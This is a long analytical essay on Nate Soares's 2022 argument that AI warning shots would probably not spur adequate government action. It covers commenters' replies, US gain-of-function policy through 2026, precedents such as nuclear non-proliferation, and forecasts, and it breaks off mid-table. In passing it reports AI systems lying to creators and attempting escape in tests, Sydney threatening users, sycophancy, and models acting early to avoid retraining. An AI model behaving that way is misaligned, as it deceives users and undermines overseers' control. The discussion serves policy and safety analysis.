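# Nate Soares's argument that AI warning shots would probably not change much

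## The 2022 post and its argument

A warning shot, in debates about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, is a visible AI failure that does less than catastrophic harm and could alert people to a larger danger. People who work on AI policy often hope that such an event would persuade governments to act where forecasts and arguments have not. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares argued that the COVID-19 pandemic had already tested this hope, and that the hope had failed. He published the post on 6 October 2022, under the username So8res, on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers read, and on the related Alignment Forum. It also appeared on the forum of the effective altruists (EAs), whose movement tries to do the most good with given resources. Many EAs work on pandemic and AI risk, and the post is largely about what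 their efforts had achieved.

Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000. He became its president in 2023, when MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon was taking over as chief executive. MIRI's research helped establish the field of AI alignment, according to *Malo Bourgon*, a short profile by the Institute for Security and Technology. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and a system that pursues other aims is misaligned. MIRI fears that frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) will build a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that is better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People would then lose control, meaning they could no longer stop or correct the system, and MIRI expects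 human extinction to follow.

The post never defines "warning shot". Soares applies the phrase to the pandemic, which was itself a catastrophe and counts as a warning only in comparison with something worse. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), a later LessWrong post that argues for MIRI's position, describes warning shots as events that often do less-than-existential harm, and calls one successful only if effective action follows. This separates the event from the response to it. An adequate response here means action strong and well-aimed enough to substantially lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. A government could pass many AI laws without meeting that standard.

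### The premises

Soares begins with advice he gave to EAs in early 2021: do everything possible to make government policy on biological risk sane, because the work is a practice run for AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, laboratory work that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. If people could not get the world to ban that after a pandemic, he told them, they would not get coordination on AI either. By his own account, then, he set the test before the result was in. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

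1. The pandemic was a very large warning about biological risk. It cost trillions of dollars and, in Soares's figure, tens of millions of lives.
2. Banning gain-of-function research was a far easier task than restraining AI, because few researchers and little money stood behind the work.
3. EAs tried hard to improve pandemic policy after the warning and achieved almost nothing.
4. Governments that fail at an easy task after a large warning will probably fail at a much harder one after a similar warning.
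5. So nobody should expect governments to coordinate on AI because of a warning shot.

Premise 4 turns the warning Soares gave EAs in 2021 into a general rule. The conclusion depends on this premise, and several commenters disputed it, arguing that governments' performance varies and that one failure proves little.

On premise 1, the commenter Fabian Schimpf pointed out that governments officially regarded the virus as a natural spillover from animals, so from their point of view there had been no warning shot about laboratories. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, replied that governments had also neglected vaccine technology, which protects against natural viruses just as well as engineered ones. He added that going from "a virus that may have leaked" to "a virus that leaked" is a much shorter mental step than going from an early AI accident to a misaligned superintelligence,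 and that a government that cannot manage the first step is unlikely to manage the second. The vaccine point does show a wider failure, but building up vaccine production is expensive and slow, so failing to do it is weaker evidence for Soares's argument than failing to enact a cheap ban would be.

Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky later gave a more direct answer in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They take no side on where the virus came from, but they argue that even a remote chance that risky research had killed millions should have been enough reason to ban the riskiest kinds.

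Premise 2 rests on two contrasts between gain-of-function research and AI. First, the forces in favour of rushing ahead with AI are enormous, whereas public money often pays for biology laboratories, and Soares puts the economic force behind gain-of-function research at "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". Second, the danger of a pandemic was easier to explain because one had just happened, while Soares calls the case for expecting an AI catastrophe "much murkier and more abstract". He allows that biosecurity experts might name better targets than gain-of-function research. He needs that concession, because another LessWrong post, *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, reports a hazy memory that leading biosecurity people were not focused on a ban, since they saw easier ways to make progress. If so, the missing ban is partly evidence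 about what advocates asked for. Soares would have to reply that the alternatives went nowhere either, and he does say that governments put no serious funding into work that might help.

Premise 3 has the weakest support. Soares speaks of "valiant effort" but describes no campaign. A commenter, mic, asked whether EAs had invested much in a ban, and suspected that they had spent more hours on building their own community. Lawrence Chan, who wrote the longest reply to Soares on LessWrong, observed that far more people at EA conferences were interested in AI policy than in policy on biological risk, and that even most of the people interested in biological risk worked on things other than gain-of-function research. Another commenter, Vaniver, argued that if EAs had not bothered to push for such an obvious policy, that was itself a bad sign for their work on AI. Vaniver may be right, but this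 would be evidence about EAs, and premise 4 is a claim about governments.

### What the post does not claim

Soares does not say that warning shots will never occur. Nor does he say that governments will do nothing after one. The title has both "probably" and "much" in it, and his complaint about the pandemic is that governments kept paying for research that made things worse while neglecting what would have helped, which is a charge of bad action more than of inaction. One commenter, NickGabs, put numbers on the difference: roughly a 20% chance of some government action aimed at reducing existential risk from AI, and a 5–10% chance of action effective enough to reduce it meaningfully. Someone could hold those numbers and accept nearly everything in the post. (NickGabs added that 5–10% is a lot if the outlook is otherwise grim.)

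The post's evidence is also narrow, since its only precedent is the pandemic. Commenters contributed the other precedents that people now cite in this debate, including nuclear non-proliferation and the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals. Soares also writes only about governments, and some readers replied that they had always expected warning shots to influence AI companies instead.

### Three positions on government help

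Soares argues mainly against the combined belief that government support is necessary for AI to go well, that governments are not providing it now, and that they will start behaving reasonably once a warning shot arrives. He considers it defensible to believe that AI will go well without government support, and the pandemic is not evidence against that view. His own reading of the evidence supports a third position, that government support is necessary and will not come.

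Before 2020, someone could say that people would take the danger seriously as it got close, and there was no recent counterexample. Soares argues that since the pandemic, optimists need to explain why the voices of reason would be so much louder and more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021. He expects most explanations to resemble a party member's confidence that the party will become popular, take power and enact the right policies.

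This shifts the burden of proof without settling the question. An optimist can meet the demand by naming something that has changed, and MIRI soon did so itself. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon (2024) wrote that the release of ChatGPT and other developments had led policymakers to discuss extinction risk, and that meaningful regulation now looked more likely, though Bourgon called the change only a glimmer of hope. MIRI moved policy and public communication ahead of technical research. According to its communications strategy of the same year, its objective became to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. ChatGPT came out less than two months after Soares's post, and its release was a product launch, not an accident. So political prospects can shift quickly for reasons that have little to do with warning shots.

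### The reply that small or familiar measures would do

Soares reports two reasons that people gave him for staying hopeful. One is that the government action AI requires may be neither large nor precise. He says he does not really understand this view and doubts he could pass an "ideological Turing test" on it, that is, state it well enough to be mistaken for someone who holds it. He guesses that its holders may believe AI will go well by default, so governments need only refrain from breaking up a company that is about to solve alignment. Or they may believe that the main thing is to keep authoritarian regimes from building advanced AI first, and that governments are good at working against such regimes.

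In Chan's fuller version, governments find it easiest to do more of what they already do. They know how to spend heavily on computing power, impose sanctions, break up or nationalise large companies, and write into law any safety norms that industry has mostly accepted. The United States was already funding AI research and sanctioning China, and the European Union was already exporting its internet rules. Such measures might be easier to get than a refusal of the next $600,000 grant for gain-of-function research, since officials had been making those grants for years. If so, premise 2 has the order of difficulty wrong for at least some AI policies.

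Chan did not find the view especially plausible, but relayed the reasoning of some academics who did. They favoured heavy regulation of the technology industry, even if it was imprecise. As Chan reconstructed it, their case assumed that the existing companies were uniquely good at AI research, that investors would leave if they stopped expecting outsized profits, and that China exerted no real pressure. Chan noted that the US government, at least, did not believe the assumption about China.

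Another commenter, Mau, questioned whether the task needs worldwide agreement. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through a few countries, so those governments could shape what everyone does with AI, at least for a time.

A familiar measure like those on Chan's list can make the problem worse. ChristianKl objected that breaking up the large technology companies would intensify the race between developers, and quanticle argued that a government that treats AI as a contest with China may race harder. Mau's point is less vulnerable to these objections because it reduces the number of governments that have to cooperate. Those few would still have to choose the right restrictions and keep them despite opposition from their own industries. Soares did not respond to Chan's or Mau's version in the LessWrong discussion. In the post he mostly expresses puzzlement, and he answers this reply less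 fully than the other one he reports.

### The reply that advisers gain influence with age

The other reason for hope is that the advisers were inexperienced. EAs had begun working on pandemic policy only a few years before COVID-19, and officials had little reason to pick them out from many other advisers. In twenty years the same people would be senior, and a second pandemic might go differently. The same would hold for AI if it became dangerous on that timescale. Soares writes that the advisers' inexperience may "screen off" the failure, a statistical term that here means that once we know the advisers were beginners, the fact that governments ignored them is weak evidence about how governments treat good advice in general.

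Chan added that influence is partly a skill, and that advocates learn how to deal with officials, how to turn money into political results and which messages work. Chan's example was California's YIMBY movement, which campaigns for more housing construction. When it started about ten years earlier, it was clumsy with legislators and the media, but it had since won a string of changes in the law. This was a crux for Chan, because if EAs were already as good at influencing government as they would ever be, the whole route was "basically unviable".

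Soares has some sympathy for this reply, but he doubts that sane advisers make much difference even when they are senior. He would love to see the idea tested as decisively as the pandemic tested governments in their current form. He offers no evidence for his doubt, so the disagreement stays open. The reply also depends on having enough time, a weakness he does not press. A junior adviser can become a senior official in twenty years but probably not in five, so the reply offers little comfort to anyone who expects dangerous AI soon.

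### The law of continued failure

At the end of the post, Soares links to the "law of continued failure", which comes from Yudkowsky (2017), *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, illustrates it with a country that protects all its bank accounts and credit applications with a nine-digit plaintext password. He predicts that the country will not reform even after a hundred million passwords leak, because a country competent enough to react well to the leak would have been competent enough to avoid the system in the first place. He argues that people who make many mistakes at once don't recognize them as mistakes, so they aren't ready to correct them when the stakes rise. A shock may give them a stronger motive to think well without making them better at it.

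Yudkowsky's law fills a gap in Soares's argument. Soares predicts how governments would respond to AI from how they responded to the pandemic, but they might improve in the meantime. Under the law, a shock will not produce that improvement. The law doesn't rule out the seniority reply, because new people in the right offices would change the institution itself before the shock arrives.

It is still a rule of thumb. Yudkowsky supports it with an illustration and an account of how people reason, not with a survey of how many institutions reformed after disasters. He also makes an exception for a system that already does most things right and fails in only one or two steps, which he says can learn from a shock. Soares and Yudkowsky give an example on the If Anyone Builds It page. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace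 the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon succeeded. They argue that AI companies are nowhere near that position, because nobody can yet carry out a comparable failure analysis inside a model.

The exception makes the law easier to apply and less gloomy, because the question becomes how well prepared an institution is beforehand. By 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky were drawing that conclusion themselves. They still called it a fantasy that a large enough shock would bring the world to its senses, but they allowed that politicians might use even a minor AI disaster to get superintelligence banned, provided that people inside governments already wanted a ban and were ready to act.

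## COVID-19 and other precedents for government action

The United States had already restricted gain-of-function research, Soares's test case, before the pandemic. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Researchers voluntarily paused work on the virus, and the US government then issued new rules, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. From 2014 to 2017 the government also paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and coronaviruses while officials considered how to limit the risks. DiEuliis and Giordano's *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World* (2022) recounts that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, supported risk studies during the pause. One study rated the chance of a coronavirus leak under US safety rules as quite low, but warned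 that an escaped virus could start outbreaks internationally.

Guidance on weighing risks against benefits replaced the pause in 2017. In the discussion under Soares's post, Vaniver traced the pause to the 2011 uproar. If that is right, a controversy over experiments that had killed nobody led to a tougher restriction than the pandemic had by 2022. Vaniver also described a 2021 Senate bill that would have made the pause permanent and, as Vaniver understood it, cut off all federal funding to institutions that did such research. The bill had stalled, as far as Vaniver could tell.

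### What changed after 2022

In May 2024 the White House required special review for more experiments. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded virus studies in Wuhan, though the rules were narrower than a 2023 proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter control, gave the rules an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) for the *New York Times*.

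In May 2025, President Trump went further with Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and called for a new policy within months. NIH acted on the suspension quickly, issuing notices on 7 May and 18 June. The second took effect immediately, according to the University of Maine's *New NIH "Dangerous Gain-of-Function" Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025). But by September the deadlines for the new policy had passed without one, and the magazine Reason (2025) reported indications that NIH was still funding risky virus research.

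The policy finally appeared in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, weakening the protection a vaccine gives, and recreating an extinct pathogen. An independent body must review any project that might come close. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. NIH director Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

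However, the policy bans only federal funding for the research. According to a footnote, stopping all such work by US entities would require new legislation. Purely computational work is still allowed unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern. The policy only encourages other countries to stop. Since it is an executive policy, a later administration could replace it, as this one replaced the 2024 rules.

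By late 2026, only the 2025 suspension had clearly taken effect. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance, although another passage allows 180. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gave mid-November as the implementation date in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency's own requirements were ready. The suspension then lifts, and projects that pass review can go ahead.

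It is unclear whether the policy targets the right research. Around 40 projects had been on hold since 2025, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Lipsitch, who gave the 2024 rules a high grade, thought the new ones could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat illness.

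### Pandemic money and the Pandemic Agreement

On the EA Forum, a commenter described a US attempt to fund the work that Soares thought would help. President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but the money was dropped before the plan became the Inflation Reduction Act. The commenter thought that advocates had enough contacts in the administration to get the item onto the agenda but too little power to defend it against competing interests, and that nobody had built public support for it. Another commenter replied that Congress seemed to have approved smaller sums, and that a quick search had found figures of about $0.5 billion and $2 billion. If so, this commenter thought, that was already a significant win.

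A British commenter's impression of the pandemic was almost the opposite of Soares's. Influencing policy had felt easy to the commenter, who was disappointed that so few people were trying. This is one person's experience in one country, as is much of the pessimistic account.

Countries also coordinated worldwide to some extent. In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement, without the United States. It does not ban gain-of-function research. The member states left the most contested part, the terms for sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines developed from them, to a later annex, and the agreement could not open for signature until they had agreed on the annex.

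Soares said all the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". That was fair for gain-of-function research in 2022, when the old pause had lapsed, the bill to revive it had stalled, and the new rules were still more than a year away. But even then it was too strong a claim about pandemic policy as a whole, given the smaller sums and the British experience.

Soares's criticism is no longer fair about gain-of-function research in the United States, where the government has now banned the funding he objected to. The ban counts against his argument even if he was writing about what effective altruists had achieved and the administration had its own reasons for it, because his inference from COVID-19 to AI depends on how governments behave after a warning. His other standard was a global ban or some equally impressive feat of coordination, and the world is still far from that.

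One EA Forum commenter, who worked on reforming institutions, wrote in 2022 that activists normally expect major legislation to take six to ten years, with many failures on the way. The commenter's example was the law that lets Medicare negotiate drug prices, which followed an eight-year, $100 million campaign. The funding ban came about six years after the pandemic began, which is ordinary by that standard, but Soares was judging the result after two and a half years. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because six years may be longer than the time between a warning and the danger itself.

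### How much one failure shows

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that even if Soares was right about the facts and the failure had lasted, his conclusion would not follow. Governments are large and varied, he wrote, and can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even when the first is objectively harder, and COVID-19 is a single example. He thought this left some hope of sane government behaviour on AI, which he tentatively put at 10%. He added that the objection would be stronger if people could name cases in which governments had handled something harder than COVID-19 well.

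Vaniver and Mau argued about the same point further down the LessWrong thread. Mau thought Soares's supporters had a poor model of which policies are tractable. Vaniver replied that the criticism was reasonable "on logical grounds but not probabilistic ones", because a failure at something that seems easy must be some evidence of failure at something that seems hard. Mau agreed that it was some evidence, but called this a much weaker claim than saying that policy probably cannot deliver what AI requires.

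They are both right, and a calculation shows what separates them. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a reader starts out 30% confident that governments would respond adequately to an AI warning shot. The reader thinks that governments of that capable kind would still fail to ban gain-of-function research 40% of the time, because performance varies so much between issues, and that less capable governments would fail 80% of the time. After seeing the failure, the reader's confidence should be

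(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.12 / 0.68 ≈ 18%.

That drop is moderate. Suppose instead that capable governments fail at easy tasks only 5% of the time, while other governments fail 90% of the time. The same failure then lowers the reader's estimate from 30% to about 2%. The disagreement is therefore about how closely a government's performance on one issue tracks its performance on another, which a single case cannot show. The lost $30 billion is not a second, independent failure, because it happened in the same country under the same political conditions.

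By 2026, the outcome to explain is a slow and partial ban. If capable governments would produce that result half the time and less capable ones 60% of the time (also invented figures), the reader ends up at about 26%, close to the starting point. On assumptions like these, the pandemic is no longer strong evidence either way.

### Bans and programmes that worked

Kokotajlo asked for the best examples of governments doing well, judged by how similar the problem was to AI risk and how competent the response was. He tentatively suggested Y2K, the date fault that threatened older computers at the start of 2000, and the ban on biological weapons. Lawrence Chan added CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, along with chemical weapons and nuclear non-proliferation. Someone else on the EA Forum proposed asteroid tracking and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid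 to secure and dismantle weapons left over from the Soviet Union.

Kaj Sotala offered a rule that would explain several of these cases. He recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had looked into the question and concluded that things are "easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". CFCs had equally effective replacements, chemical weapons were not very useful in modern war, and few people wanted human cloning. Sotala cited no publication, so the rule is best treated as a plausible hypothesis.

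| Case | How much anyone wanted the thing | Resemblance to AI |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Little, once industry had substitutes | Weak: advanced AI has no harmless substitute |
| Chemical weapons | Little among major powers | Partial: rivals had to verify each other's compliance, but gave up little |
| Nuclear weapons | A great deal | Closest: powerful, dangerous and wanted by many states, but not a source of profit |
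| Y2K | Nobody wanted the fault | Weak: a known defect with a fixed deadline |
| Nunn-Lugar | Moderately; the new owners struggled to pay for the arsenals | Partial: dangerous technology, but the owners accepted help |
| Asteroid tracking | Nobody wants an impact | Weak: no industry opposes the work |

Most of the list therefore supports Sandberg's rule, which suggests that AI will be hard to restrict because companies and governments want it very much. Chan made the same point: AI research is more useful than many of the military technologies that governments have failed to ban, and it makes money, while weapons cost money to maintain. Chan had also wondered about early welfare and environmental programmes, but Esben Kran replied that those also served their governments' interests. Bismarck introduced social insurance to undermine the socialists, and Denmark developed wind power after the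 oil crises of the 1970s.

But the rule does not explain gain-of-function research. Soares himself says hardly anyone wanted it, and Chan guessed that banning it should be about as hard as banning chemical weapons. A funding ban in one country still took six years, so low demand apparently makes a ban possible but doesn't make anyone push for it.

Nuclear non-proliferation is the one case that fits Kokotajlo's objection well. Mau argued that nuclear weapons have spread very slowly even though states had far stronger reasons to want them than anyone has to do gain-of-function research. Chan agreed that stopping their spread was probably the harder task, but said conditions were special because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop it and many smaller states depended on one or the other for their security. Mau answered that this concession was enough, because it meant governments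 had succeeded at a harder task than the one they failed at. Mau also guessed that a striking AI accident would give the United States and China a similar shared interest in discouraging risky AI. That last step is speculative, because the United States and China would have to restrain themselves, while the Cold War superpowers kept their own weapons and tried to stop others from getting them.

### The prediction that a disaster would curtail AI research

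Four months before Soares's post, the LessWrong user lc (2022) rejected the comparison with COVID-19 in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* and proposed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a precedent instead. Activists had said for years that nuclear power was unsafe, and nuclear scientists had told them that a meltdown was impossible. Then a reactor partly melted down. No deaths were conclusively linked to the accident, but in lc's telling the activists then won regulation so heavy that new plants no longer made economic sense.

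The crucial difference, according to lc, is that people see a pandemic as a natural event but can blame a reactor accident on the reactor's owner. If the media could pin millions of deaths on a large technology company's AI laboratory, lc expected a clumsy but enormous response, more like the one to the September 11 attacks, that would come close to shutting down AI research. On this view, US laboratories doing gain-of-function research escaped such a response because COVID-19 had not come from them.

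Commenters found the contrast useful but incomplete. One listed other differences between the two cases: a country can prevent meltdowns on its own territory by acting alone, regulation that slows growth is a less visible cost than public spending on pandemics, and the anti-nuclear lobby was probably much larger than any lobby for pandemic preparedness. lc conceded that this was a better explanation than the post's own. Another commenter pointed out that the public pressure had really been against military uses of nuclear power, which had largely escaped regulation. By analogy, the public might lose access to powerful chips while AI laboratories carried on. A third thought the effect of regulation depended on hardware. If advanced AI needs specialised machines that only large corporations can afford, regulation could work surprisingly well, but if it runs on an old laptop, regulation will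 be about as ineffective as the laws against strong encryption have been.

Three Mile Island also supports lc's argument less clearly than lc suggested, because orders for new US reactors had already fallen steeply in the years before the accident. But later gain-of-function policy gives lc some support. US officials tightened the rules partly because of American funding for work in Wuhan, so even an unproven suspicion that humans were to blame influenced policy.

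In the post, lc predicted that the response would be large, but not that it would be adequate. The post allows that much of it would be performative or counterproductive, and that people "might still fail". It also calls such an accident unlikely, because an AI able to cause a disaster on that scale could probably finish the job. Soares could accept nearly all of this.

### Whether past successes settle the matter

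A critic on the EA Forum wrote that Soares seemed to have assumed that governments are rational and then despaired on finding they are not. The critic cited Y2K, Nunn-Lugar and asteroid tracking, and argued that the response to a threat depends on factors such as whether it affects decision-makers personally, how suddenly the harm arrives and whether workable options already exist.

Rob Bensinger answered that the list misses Soares's point, which is that AI is a much harder problem than any governments have ever solved, including those on the list. Bensinger argued that before putting much hope in governments, people would need clear signs that EAs can get at least one of them to perform better than any government in history. The pandemic was probably the last good chance to look for such signs, he said, and EAs had not even got governments to do as well as they had on Y2K. He still thought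 marginal improvements were worth having, but he objected to plans that fail unless governments behave sanely.

This reply preserves the conclusion but makes COVID-19 almost irrelevant to it. Bensinger more or less said so, calling the claim "overdetermined" without further data. If AI requires an unprecedented performance from governments, pessimists hardly need the pandemic as evidence, and past successes don't help optimists. The argument then depends mainly on how hard the AI problem is. Bensinger quoted Yudkowsky on this point, who granted that a narrow supply chain for AI chips might make control more feasible, much as scarce uranium and difficult centrifuges helped to contain nuclear weapons. But Yudkowsky added that nuclear weapons do not produce "streams of gold" up to some unknown threshold and then ignite the atmosphere, and that better software will not let someone build one with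 far less material. He would be a lot more cheerful about a few great powers controlling advanced AI if more powerful systems brought no more wealth and it were clear at what point they became dangerous.

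## The steps from a warning shot to a safer outcome

A warning shot could make a safer outcome somewhat more likely, however hard the AI problem is. For that to happen, the warning has to come early enough, people have to recognise what it shows, someone with power has to act on it, and the action has to fit the danger. Soares's post concentrates on the third step and considers only governments. Many of the remaining replies therefore concern other steps or other actors.

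### Whether a warning comes in time

In 2022, people who took the danger seriously gave very different odds of getting any warning at all. Rob Bensinger put the chance at 12%, the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen at under 10%, and the forecaster Eli Lifland at 75%. They did not all have the same event in mind. Bensinger meant one that people widely blame on AI, about as sudden as the September 11 attacks and at least a tenth as shocking and deadly, which implies roughly 300 deaths. Lifland thought that an event could be useful without resembling what researchers fear most, as long as it frightened people about AI and someone had a plan ready. Bensinger also thought a late warning more likely than an early one. He gave 6% to a warning more than six years before advanced AI destroys or saves the world, and 10% to one in the last six years. (The two overlap, since there could be several warnings.)

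On the If Anyone Builds It page, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to stop it, so a warning would almost have to come from a much weaker system. A 2026 post on the EA Forum gives two reasons to expect such failures from weaker systems. Companies often retrain and replace their models, so a misaligned model might expect to lose its aims before it was strong enough to succeed, and might therefore act early. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, so one that was expert at hacking could still misjudge its chances of success.

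By 2026 there had already been small warnings, since AI agents had caused several security incidents, including one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bensinger's scenario of a warning shot that kills 300 people was still hypothetical.

### Whether people recognise it

The essayist Gwern doubts that people would recognise a warning shot. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* gives the example of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Microsoft patched the behaviour, people set Sydney's words to music, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". Gwern concludes that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing bad happens in a warning shot, people can disagree about whether it was a warning or just an easily patched bug. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot has therefore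 not committed to being convinced by any particular event.

Gwern adds that a weak AI's attempts at deception will look amateurish and even adorable, like a small child's threats. Those threats are funny because nearly all children become moral adults, but nobody has that assurance about AI. People also tend to treat a near miss as proof of safety. After a factory explodes, investigators usually find earlier warnings that staff ignored because each had passed without harm, a pattern called normalisation of deviance.

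The argument that people would find a warning shot adorable works best for near misses. Gwern counts only harmless events as warning shots, but Bensinger and others include events that kill people, and the argument doesn't apply to those. Even after a deadly event, people would have to agree on the cause. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that after an AI accident people would blame the company's chief executive for being evil and see no general problem with AI.

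COVID-19 shows how long a dispute over causes can last. In the comments under Soares's post, Roko predicted significant action if strong technical evidence of a laboratory origin emerged. He suggested funding dozens of investigators for up to a decade to look for it. Another commenter thought such an investigation would be nearly worthless, because China held the missing data and most people would judge the findings by their politics. Roko was too pessimistic about acting under uncertainty, since the US banned funding for gain-of-function research without such proof.

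An AI-assisted pandemic could be even harder to trace. Investigators would have to establish where the pathogen came from and whether AI had made a real difference. A company might have the relevant conversations on its servers, but it might have deleted them or prefer to keep quiet. A careful attacker would also spread the work over several accounts and models.

Recognition is central to Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 restatement of the argument on the If Anyone Builds It page. They recall people saying around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, with little public reaction. People could excuse each case because the model did it only some of the time, in a contrived laboratory setting, and was perhaps playing a role. Soares and Yudkowsky do not expect the signs to become clearer in proportion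 to the danger, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

They also expect repetition to dull the alarm. They call this the "Lemoine effect" after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who declared in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. As AI systems try a little harder to escape, and then more competently, people will treat each attempt as old news until one works and it is too late to react.

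People might draw the wrong lesson even from an undeniable disaster, because a weak AI would have caused it. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies could reply that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say that a smarter model would have detected the trick. Anthropic has already made a milder version of this argument, using a warning about AI as a reason to build more of it. After disrupting a cyber operation in 2025 in which its own coding agent had done most of the work, the company said it should keep developing such models because defenders need the same abilities, which may well be true.

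The Lemoine effect is plausible for failures that grow gradually, but a sudden jump in ability can still surprise people, as ChatGPT did without any accident. Soares and Yudkowsky acknowledge that a new invention or an unrelated social effect of AI might turn the public against AI.

### Companies as the ones who act

Several alignment researchers replied to Soares that they had never counted on governments. Evan Hubinger, who later joined Anthropic, was unsure whether warning shots would occur, but hoped they would change the behaviour of large AI laboratories already sensitive to the risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Rohin Shah of DeepMind expected a warning shot to make it clear that the risk was real, which would draw more people into alignment research and make it easier to get companies to adopt specific safety techniques. Shah agreed that a warning shot could not replace a technical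 solution.

The pandemic provides little evidence about whether AI companies would change their plans after a warning shot, because a company can act without a law or a treaty, and its staff can understand a failure in their own model better than legislators can. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor.

A second difficulty, which Soares and Yudkowsky illustrate with Apollo 1, is that nobody can yet trace a failure inside a model to its cause, so even a thoroughly alarmed company might not know what to fix. When an AI misbehaves, they write, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare. Their example is sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering and agreeing with users, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after high-profile cases of psychosis and suicide.

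### Two estimates from 2022

Larsen agreed with Soares about governments, but thought that machine learning researchers mattered more and would be easier to persuade. Larsen estimated three probabilities:

- A warning shot happens: under 10%.
- Given a warning, civilisation puts more resources into alignment and becomes more cautious about making AI more capable: about 80%.
- Given both, this is enough to build and deploy aligned AI before the world is destroyed: about 70%.

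Multiplied together, these give at most 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 5.6%.

At Larsen's request, Lifland wrote down a forecast before reading Larsen's. It had four parts: at least one warning happens (75%), the alignment community has a good plan for reacting (50%), the community has enough influence to get the plan carried out (35%), and the plan turns a doomed future into a flourishing one (5%). The product is about 0.66%, which Lifland considered fairly high for a single way of making a difference to AI risk.

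The two totals measure different things. Larsen's is the chance that a warning comes, people respond and things go well, including in worlds that would have gone well anyway. If half of those worlds would have (an invented figure), the chance that the warning made the difference would be only 2.8%. Lifland's is the chance that a warning would save a world that was otherwise doomed. Multiplying it by the chance of doom gives the change in the overall odds of survival, which is about a third of a percentage point if the chance of doom is 50%.

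Comparing the totals also hides the biggest disagreement between Larsen and Lifland, which is about what happens after a warning. Once a warning has happened, Larsen's figures give a 56% chance of a good outcome by this route, while Lifland's give a 0.9% chance of a rescue. But Larsen was more pessimistic than Lifland about getting a warning in the first place.

Larsen expected OpenAI to move most of its resources into alignment after a warning, and estimated that about 100 people there worked on capabilities and 30 on alignment. Habryka disputed this optimism. He did not know of 30 people at OpenAI who were working on keeping AI from killing everyone, and thought it "kind of crazy" to say there were. If Habryka was right, OpenAI would have had fewer people to build on after a warning. He also offered to bet against the 80%, though he noted that bets about doomsday are awkward to settle.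 Larsen said he would easily revise the 70% figure.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, asked about warning shots in two small studies. The first, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), brought together 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with strong prediction records, for eight weeks in April and May 2023. One question asked about "escalating warning shots", meaning two separate events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. Participants answered one version in about ten minutes and another in about an hour. The table gives each group's median answers.

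| Group and version | Chance of the events | Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if they happen | Risk if they don't |
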